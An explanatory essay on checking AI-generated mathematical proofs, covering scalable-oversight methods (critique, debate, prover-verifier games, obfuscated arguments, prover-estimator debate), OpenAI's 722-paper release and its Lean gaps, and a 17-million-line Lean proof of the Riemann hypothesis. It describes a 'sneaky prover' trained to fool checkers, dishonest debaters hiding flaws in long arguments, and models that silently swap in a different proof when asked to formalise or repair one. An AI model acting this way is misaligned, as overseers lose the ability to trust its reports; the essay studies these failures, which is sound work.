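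About eight hours later, Vakil added an update. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that several people had told him of problems they had found with the help of different AI models. The Chinese news agency 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reports that one important calculation may be wrong and that another inference does not hold.

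Conrad may already have known about some of the problems, because he had given extensive feedback that Masullo was still working into the text. It would therefore be unfair to say that AI found in hours what an expert had missed in months. Masullo also knew that the draft contained many errors and had planned to spend about another year on revisions. The chapter that was supposed to reach the conclusion was only a placeholder, which a reader could see without AI. The reports also don't include the number of AI objections that turned out to be mistaken.

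No group of specialists could read 940 pages in eight hours, but readers using AI raised specific objections in that time, which Masullo and Conrad could then examine. The Kepler referees had no such help with their 250 pages.

An AI model asked to repair a proof may substitute a different one. 羅 (2026) reports in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* that, according to the mathematical physicist John Baez, some AI agents assigned to fix the gaps in Masullo's proof switched halfway through to the proof made with Claude. The result might be a correct proof of the theorem, but it would not show whether Masullo's own approach works. A supervisor who asks a model to fix an error should therefore check that the repaired proof still follows the original argument.

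### Critique

Researchers in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people supervise AI work that they could not evaluate unaided, try to build on the fact that objections are easier to check than whole proofs. Their simplest proposal is critique:

1. One model writes a proof.
2. Another model points to a particular step and explains why it fails.
3. A person checks only that objection.
4. Training rewards the critic for objections that the person confirms.

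Dekoninck and colleagues used a similar method while building their corpus. After several hundred proofs, they began showing the judges a summary by o4-mini that listed possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. They did not agree with o4-mini's own verdicts significantly more often afterwards, which suggests that they were still judging the proofs independently.

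When a critic finds no flaw in a proof, the proof may be correct, or the critic may have missed the flaw. The critic may even have signs that something is wrong but be unable to express them as an objection. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed, but that models could often recognise a poor answer without being able to say what was wrong with it.

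### Debate

A critic's objection can be as technical as the proof, and so just as hard for a person to check. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that the prover and the critic take turns answering each other until their disagreement is small enough for the human judge to settle. Training rewards whichever side the judge picks.

Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check one. The author states exactly what the first 512 steps establish, and the critic has to say which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the half the critic chooses, and after ten rounds one step is left for the judge to check. A critic who knows where a proof is wrong can choose the half with the mistake each time, so that the judge checks the false step. If the author is honest, the last step will be sound whichever halves the critic chooses.

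The debate over Weber's argument about primes would end almost at once, because the critic would point to the false line and give 9 as a counterexample.

Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle a far larger class of questions by listening to a debate than by reading a single proof, provided both sides play perfectly. The experimental results are less clear. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges got 88% of the answers right after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

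A judge who has not read a story can learn a lot from debaters who quote it, whereas someone supervising a proof can already see the whole text but cannot assess it. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge did not. On other tasks, including mathematics, it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

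### Training a prover to convince a weaker checker

Instead of helping the reader, developers can train the model to write proofs that are easier to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their method goes roughly as follows:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
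2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. Add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training material and train it again.
4. Repeat.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier a steady supply of persuasive mistakes, which the verifier has to learn to tell from real solutions. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover could learn whatever style the verifier rates highly, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to pass the simplest tests.

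Kirchner and colleagues then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had used only a small model and no human readers. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the same training also produced a model that was good at deceiving people. Making solutions more readable also reduced performance, as the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

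This method seems hard to extend to new theorems. Training the verifier and rewarding the two provers both require knowing which solutions are correct, and for research mathematics somebody would have to supply those verdicts. Developers could train on problems with known answers and hope that the provers also write clearly when they work on open ones. That might happen, but a clear proof of an open problem can still contain an error unlike any in the verifier's training data.

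### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about 1,024 steps, the critic had to know where the mistake was. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) explains why this requirement is a serious weakness. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, although neither side could say where.

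For example, let N be a 600-digit product of two huge primes. A dishonest author claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The author splits this range into 1,000 parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. The critic knows that N is not prime, because quick tests show this without revealing a factor. But finding the factor is far beyond any known method, so neither the critic nor the author can tell which claim is false.

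The critic can only guess. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the guess will be wrong, and the debate will move to a range that really does contain no factor. (In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but most mathematical questions have no such shortcut.)

The judge now has no good rule to follow, because the judge cannot tell a correct proof from an obfuscated false one. If an author wins whenever the critic fails to find the flaw, authors can win with false proofs by making them long and tangled. But if a critic can win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere", critics can defeat every long proof, including the correct ones.

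Something like this happened without any dishonesty when Simpson disputed Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but could not find the wrong step in their proof.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They change what the critic has to do. The critic becomes an estimator, who gives probabilities instead of pointing at the flaw:

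1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim, until they reach something that the judge can check.

In the example of the 600-digit number N, an honest estimator would give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates allow for one claim being false, and so for N not being prime. To beat the estimates, the prover would have to find a claim whose estimate is noticeably off, but it can't locate the factor either. The estimator therefore no longer has to solve a harder problem than the prover did, and the prover gains nothing from an error it can't locate.

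This approach requires an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability, which is that the probability of the main claim must not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Without it, an honest prover could struggle to defend a correct proof. Suppose a correct proof has 1,000 steps, and an estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%. Each estimate is almost exactly right, so the prover has very little to object to. Yet if the doubts are independent, the estimates imply only a 37% chance that all 1,000 steps hold.

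The guarantee also requires that training finds good strategies for both sides, that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, and that the judge is reliable about the smallest claims. The last requirement is probably the easiest to accept in mathematics, where proofs can be broken into very small claims.

Stability is much harder to accept for mathematical proofs. A proof normally fails if any one step fails, so a long proof is close to the worst case. An argument with several independent routes to its conclusion would be more stable, and some mathematics does seem to tolerate errors in this way, including the work built on Voevodsky's faulty lemma and the classification of finite simple groups. But mathematicians discovered this only after someone had found the error, and nobody has shown how to tell in advance which long proofs can tolerate one.

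Formal proof avoids the difficulty, because nobody has to guess which of the thousand steps is false.

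## OpenAI's 2026 proofs and the formal code attached to them

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, all written by an unreleased internal model. Some came with Lean code, which a computer can check, and the rest had only a written proof.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to roughly one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. The papers were therefore heavily filtered, and their reliability depends on how good the filter was. Google's Aletheia also discarded most of its attempts at the Erdős problems, and more than two thirds of what it kept was wrong.

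*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on computer science, combinatorics and related subjects, includes ambitious titles such as "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors" and "Matrix multiplication with exponent at most 9/4". It also quotes OpenAI's warning that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

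Sources disagree about how many papers have Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, puts the share at around 45% in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He also counts 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of 722. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers, but they may have counted groups by mistake, since 162 is 44% of 372. By any of these counts, more than half of the papers have only a written proof.

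### One sign error and three withdrawals

Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three manuscripts was about Weil classes, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture.

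None of the three had Lean code. A wrong sign in a long calculation is a subtle error because the line looks the same either way. It is also the kind of error Lean catches most reliably, since the kernel would reject any later step that needed the other sign.

金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper, but does not identify who found it. If an outside specialist found the error within a day, people were reading at least some of the papers closely. If OpenAI found it, the company was still running checks that it could have run before publishing.

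OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts at about the same time, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation. On 12 November, five weeks later, Buzzard still gave the number of retractions as three.

The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the papers, but that figure is a poor guide to how many are wrong. All three came from one mistake, so they count as one piece of evidence, and nobody knows how many papers a specialist has read carefully. If specialists had read all of the roughly 430 papers without Lean code and found one serious mistake, such mistakes would be very rare. If they had read only 20, one mistake would suggest a rate of about 5%, or about twenty more mistakes in the papers they hadn't read.

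### Lean files that leave out the main theorem

A paper with Lean code may still need its main theorem checked. Buzzard found that around 38 of the 290 Lean files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. Some of these files contain only intermediate results.

One of them accompanies a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The multiplicity of a point on a geometric object measures how badly the object is pinched or crossed there. It is 1 at a smooth point and 2 at the sharp tip of the curve y² = x³. Christer Lech conjectured that this number cannot go down when moving to a larger object in a certain well-behaved way. OpenAI's paper claims to prove the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a more limited result. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself.

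OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisation was unfinished. This is not evidence of deception, but a hurried reader who sees a paper called a proof of Lech's conjecture next to a Lean file that compiles will naturally conclude that a program has checked the proof.

If each of the 290 files belongs to one paper, about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, have code that at least states the main theorem. Buzzard lists tests that somebody has to run before relying on even this code. By mid-November nobody had run them systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

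### What the Navier–Stokes code proves

A month before the big release, OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It showed that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether this could happen, and the question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published both a written proof and Lean code, and the Lean code does prove the main theorem.

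Lean affected when results were announced as well as how they were checked. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how, hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress that he and Levent Alpöge had made on related problems. Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check had not finished. The blog's author remarks that Lean had become a kind of time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way others can follow. The written version can then be produced afterwards or alongside, and nobody has to make it match the Lean version.

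In September Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared them. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that Lean code can show a theorem to be true without showing that the written proof is right. They distinguish two jobs that both go by the name of autoformalisation:

- **Proving the same theorem.** Somebody has already put the theorem into Lean correctly. The AI then uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it.
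- **Translating the text.** The AI has to carry over every definition, statement and argument without changing the meaning.

It is easy to tell whether the first job has succeeded, because the code either compiles without gaps or it doesn't. But that test doesn't cover the written proof. If the written proof contains a false step, code that follows it faithfully will fail, and the AI will keep trying until it finds an argument that works, without having to report the mistake.

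### A false proof turned into a correct one

Their simplest example needs only school algebra. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. The written proof they supplied is wrong. It says that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1.

The roots are the right numbers, but the double one is 1. The correct factorisation is

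p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The square is never negative and x + 1 is non-negative for x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows. The false version is wrong twice, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

| x | p(x) | False factorisation | Correct factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Anyone who tested the false factorisation only at the two roots would find nothing wrong with it.

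Bastounis and colleagues gave the false proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned code that compiled but used the correct factorisation. A user could rely on this code to learn that the theorem was true, but would be misled by taking its acceptance to mean that the original proof was right.

In a second example, the model replaced a correct written proof with a different proof in Lean. The theorem is that if A is a symmetric table of numbers, the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A has zeros off the diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Most mathematicians would prefer the Lean proof, but it does not check the written one.

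People also sometimes formally verify a different proof from the one they wrote up. Hales's team verified a rebuilt proof of the Kepler conjecture and left the 1998 text unchecked but, unlike in OpenAI's case, the team said so.

### Four derivatives or five

The Navier–Stokes mismatches are of the same kind but larger. One concerns a lemma about functions on a torus, which here means a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function F with average zero, the lemma gives a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction equals F. It also limits the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F.

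The written lemma needs the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues found needs them up to order m + 5, and so do similar theorems elsewhere in the code. A bound that needs more derivatives of F is weaker, so the Lean theorem does not prove the written lemma.

The four comes from a short calculation. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers, and |k| is the size of k.

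1. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. To get φ, divide each wave by a number that depends on the direction. That number can be as small as about 1/|k|, so this step can multiply the wave by |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ.

The wave now has size at most about 1/|k|³. Adding these bounds over all the waves bounds the whole function. The number of frequencies at distance about r from zero is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum over r of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and that sum is finite.

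| Derivatives of F used | Size of each wave at the end | Sum over all frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| m + 3 | 1/\|k\|² | infinite |
| m + 4 (written proof) | 1/\|k\|³ | finite |
| m + 5 (Lean code) | 1/\|k\|⁴ | finite |

So the written estimate is fine if the bound in the second step holds, and that bound is a standard fact about how badly fractions approximate √2. The Lean code loses one power because it uses a general-purpose lemma that sums 1/|k|⁴. F is smooth, so it always has a fifth derivative. The difference would matter only if a later step depended on the exact number of derivatives.

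The other mismatch, in the part of the paper showing that two solutions must coincide, is more worrying. The written proof bounds a certain pressure term using B, which measures the size of the difference between the two velocities within a region. The bound in the Lean code also involves A, which measures how fast that difference changes from place to place. The paper bounds B in terms of A but not A in terms of B, so substitution can't turn the Lean estimate into the written one. The written proof also relies on a published theorem about a family of operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators but needs an extra derivative. Lean has therefore not checked this step of the written proof.

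None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about that. They also accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They told GPT-6 Astra which passages they were suspicious of and asked it to look for discrepancies. It found each of these two in a little over three minutes, but checking its answers by hand took them much longer.

### How much the code says about the written proof

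Bastounis and colleagues say in their abstract that this process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That is a little too strong, because accepted code does rule out the possibility that the theorem is false. Beyond that, its value depends on how good the AI is at replacing bad arguments.

The approval formula makes this precise if we treat accepted code as an approval of the written proof. Suppose the AI can formalise every correct proof, so s = 1, and let f be the share of wrong written proofs for which it still produces code that Lean accepts. The code then multiplies the odds that the written proof is right by 1/f, which is 10 if the AI succeeds for one wrong proof in ten, but only 1.25 if it succeeds for eight in ten. Accepted code from a weak model that could do little more than transcribe would therefore be quite good evidence about the text, and better evidence than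 code from a strong model, which can prove the theorem some other way.

A supervisor can avoid much of this problem by fixing more of the formal statements in advance. If someone had written the false factorisation as a separate Lean statement and required the AI to prove it, no proof could have compiled, because the statement is false at x = 0. Someone could also state the lemma in Lean as written, with m + 4 derivatives, and require a proof. The supervisor then has to compare a few dozen statements with the paper instead of one, which is more work but still far less than reading the proof. This shows that every intermediate claim in the paper is true, though it doesn't guarantee that the arguments between those claims match the paper's.

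*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a paper by physicists on disordered quantum systems, takes a similar view. It accepts that formal checking gives very strong assurance about the formal theorem, but notes that the formal version may not match the original statement and argument. For long machine-generated proofs, it recommends taking out manageable pieces and rederiving them by familiar methods, possibly with help from AI.

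### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that they summarise as saying faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The proof is sound, but the summary overstates the theorem.

They imagine a textbook that contains a long list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

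The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no n fits the author's definition. Lean can still accept the theorem even though r is undefined, because the usual Lean function for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1 is correct.

A faithful translator should have refused. To refuse in the right cases, it would have to determine whether n exists for each polynomial on the list. A theorem from 1970 shows that polynomial equations can encode any computer program, so that a given equation has a solution exactly when a given program eventually stops on a given input. With nine or more unknowns, deciding whether the equation has no solution for some n is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program runs forever on some input.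 No program can do that correctly in every case, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program stops on one given input. The question becomes harder without limit as the definitions become more elaborate.

The theorem applies only to a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a refusal, and that is right about every polynomial on an infinite list. The translator must also determine on its own whether the author's definition makes sense. If it may answer "I don't know", the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't rule out a translator that writes "suppose that n exists" into the Lean statement and flags the assumption for the author, roughly as a careful human translator would.

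We can also infer very little about any one paper from a worst-case result like this. Nobody can write a program that decides for every program whether it will stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. In a real paper, the author is supposed to prove that n exists before using it, and the translator only has to translate that proof. The missing derivative in the Navier–Stokes code came from a test that checks only whether the code compiles, not from undecidability.

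There is better evidence that translation is hard in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about half a million lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had managed only the parts already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models. A few people who knew both Lean and the subject saw the problem quickly, but textbook statements are much easier to recognise than the estimates in a new research paper.

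### The objection from human attention

DeMillo and Lipton would reject the release even if every paper in it were correct. They now add an economic argument to their old one about proof as a social process. An AI company can now produce a proof for almost nothing, but reading one takes as much work as ever. If such proofs keep arriving, readers will fall further behind, and good results will be lost among bad or pointless ones. They say that OpenAI, by publishing 722 papers at once, was asking mathematicians to give up their own research and work as its unpaid "content moderators".

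This objection still applies when a proof comes with Lean code, because a machine check shows a reader only whether the proof is verified. DeMillo and Lipton compare knowing that a machine has "solved" a problem to knowing the trillionth digit of π. They want proofs to supply ideas that people can use elsewhere.

They are right that attention is the scarce resource, but they also insist that nobody is obliged to read the papers. If so, the release demands less of mathematicians than they say. Their better point comes from Terence Tao, who warned that undigested machine solutions can contaminate a subject. A doctoral student working on Lech's conjecture, for example, can spend weeks checking OpenAI's paper, switch to another problem, or ignore the paper and risk proving something already known.

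DeMillo and Lipton also undervalue the one bit of information that a theorem is true. Someone who needs Lech's conjecture as a step in another argument would be very glad to know for certain that it is true, even if the proof contained no new ideas. OpenAI also published papers in ordinary prose alongside the code. DeMillo and Lipton call the results unreadable, but they do not examine any particular manuscript to show it.

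As a modest practical step, they challenge OpenAI to pick one theorem, submit an abstract for a short talk at an American Mathematical Society meeting, and send somebody who can explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for these talks. A talk would show whether anyone at the company understands the proof, which would help readers decide whether to spend a week on the paper. It would not establish that the proof is correct.

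### How many hours of refereeing?

Greiffenhagen's figures for journals and First Proof's figure of a day and a half (about 12 hours) per AI solution give a rough idea of the refereeing burden. The last column assumes that a full-time referee works 1,800 hours a year.

| Basis | Hours per paper | Hours for 722 papers | Full-time years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal average | 8–10 | 5,800–7,200 | 3–4 |
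| First Proof | 12 | 8,700 | 5 |
| A hard paper | 50 | 36,100 | 20 |

These hours cover one report on each paper, and a second opinion would double them. The lower figures are probably too low, because journal referees don't usually check every line, and First Proof's graders had short solutions to grade and a correct answer to compare them with.

The Lean code somewhat reduces the time needed for refereeing. If it takes two hours to confirm that a Lean statement matches the paper, and nine hours to referee a paper without usable code, then the 252 papers whose code states the main theorem would need about 500 hours and the other 470 about 4,200. The total is roughly 4,700 hours, compared with 6,500 if referees read everything. But the shorter check supports confidence only in the theorems. To trust the written proofs as well, referees would have to read those 252 papers in full, which would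 use up the hours saved.

Suppose that 90% of the 470 papers are correct, which is only a guess. If the referees, like the reader in the first section, accept 95% of correct papers and 20% of wrong ones, they would approve about 402 correct papers and 9 wrong ones, and reject 21 correct ones. After the 4,200 hours of refereeing, which is two or more years of full-time work, mathematicians would have a much cleaner collection but still wouldn't know which nine papers were wrong.

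Mathematicians as a profession could manage four or five thousand hours of refereeing, but they couldn't divide the work freely, because only a handful of specialists may be able to follow some of the papers. A group in the release contains about two papers on average, so one specialist would need around 17 hours to referee a group at the journal rate, and close to 100 if both papers were hard. Many people could do that once, but few could do it every month on top of their other refereeing. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) cites an October notice from the journal *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* about the steps it was taking to deal with rising submissions.

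### The case for publishing anyway

OpenAI already had the results, so the alternative to publishing them was to keep them private. Mathematicians would then have spent more years on problems the company had solved, unable to find mistakes in the solutions or use the ideas. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and published the papers with rules for revising and citing them. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI corrects mistakes when it can and withdraws a paper when it can't, an iterative process the spokesperson compared to that for any other research manuscript. The response to the sign error partly supports this, since the papers came down within a day, with an explanation.

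Some of the results may also be extraordinary. TechSpot quotes the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich as writing that the reported progress towards the Riemann hypothesis would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had done it.

The advisory group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying that such tests help it develop tools for science. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so for nearly all the others, a specialist who gets stuck on a step cannot see how the model arrived at it. According to 金融界, an association of mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the association's statement.

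There are strong reasons to publish the proofs, but OpenAI didn't have to publish them all at once or in this state. It could have released the statements of all its theorems on the first day, so that nobody wasted time trying to prove them, and then released each paper when it was ready. It could also have labelled the 38 or so Lean files that leave out the main theorem, which would have taken the company far less time than outsiders spent finding them.

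DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that OpenAI has started having expert referees screen selected manuscripts. They object that the company picks the referees and that the referees know where the papers came from. The first objection is fair, because a company can choose friendly readers. The second is weaker, since referees in mathematics usually know who wrote a paper, and knowing that it came from an AI may make them read more carefully. OpenAI could instead help fund a panel that academics choose, as AI companies did for First Proof.

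It could also formalise the main theorems of the remaining 470 papers, using machine time instead of specialists' time. Each success would replace about nine hours of refereeing with perhaps two hours of comparing statements. If repeated attempts to formalise a paper failed, that paper would be a good one for a specialist to read first.

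## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof too long for anyone to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it only as Lean code, so there was no paper that the code could disagree with. Nobody, including Alpöge, had read all of it.

### What the hypothesis claims

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

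ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, so it has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum makes sense only if the real part is above 1, but a standard method extends ζ to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

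These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which is 1,000 when the limit is a million.

Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that the generalised hypothesis often includes broader families of functions, which the code does not cover.

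### Seventeen million lines

The release consisted of a four-page note and 175,187 files of code. Maier counts about 17 million lines, with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. Alpöge also had a prose version, drafted with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

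According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related bound. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the result to understand what was new.

The final stage lasted from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge modelled his approach on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 gave an elementary proof of a similar hypothesis about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 10 solutions.

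Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a tenfold zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a long chain of theta lifts to imitate one. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts.

A much simplified inequality shows why √X is a good length. Let R be the error in the sum and m the number of lifts. Each lift adds to the gain, but the cost of controlling the lifts grows like m². Ignoring constants and smaller factors, this gives mR ≤ X + m², and so

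R ≤ X/m + m.

If X is a million, 10 lifts and 100,000 lifts both give a bound of 100,010. The best choice is 1,000 lifts, which gives 2,000. In general, the best number of lifts is √X, which leaves an error of about the size that the Riemann hypothesis allows.

Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. His supervision was therefore very different from that of Schwartz, who caught Claude's errors because he could have done the calculation himself. Alpöge chose the direction and recognised promising ideas, but his approval of the finished proof was weak evidence that every step was right. Stronger evidence had to come from Lean.

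### Is it the right statement?

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted on Xena four questions to ask when somebody says that a proof "is checked in Lean":

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. He gives a two-line Lean version in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean only requires a statement to be well formed.

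Nobody could prove this version. A slip that makes the statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the problem with zero but typed a in place of b, so that the statement became aⁿ + aⁿ ≠ cⁿ. That follows from the nth root of 2 not being a fraction, which is a homework exercise. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, and the file could still have "Fermat's Last Theorem" in its name. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

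A mathematician who knows Lean can check two lines of it at a glance, but some statements depend on many definitions. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups uses Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from that library, and Buzzard considers around 5,600 of them crucial because they contain the definitions. They include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. As of mid-November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

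Buzzard says that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group, so the theorem would be false and no proof could compile. This is a good argument against mistakes that make the list too short, but it doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one of the infinite families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the code would still compile.

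The length of a proof therefore has little to do with how hard its statement is to check:

| Theorem | Formal proof | What a person must read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million lines | a line or two |
| Classification of finite simple groups | complete | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | a few lines, already in Mathlib |
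| Hodge conjecture | none | more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling a formal proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about its work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that even on this machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

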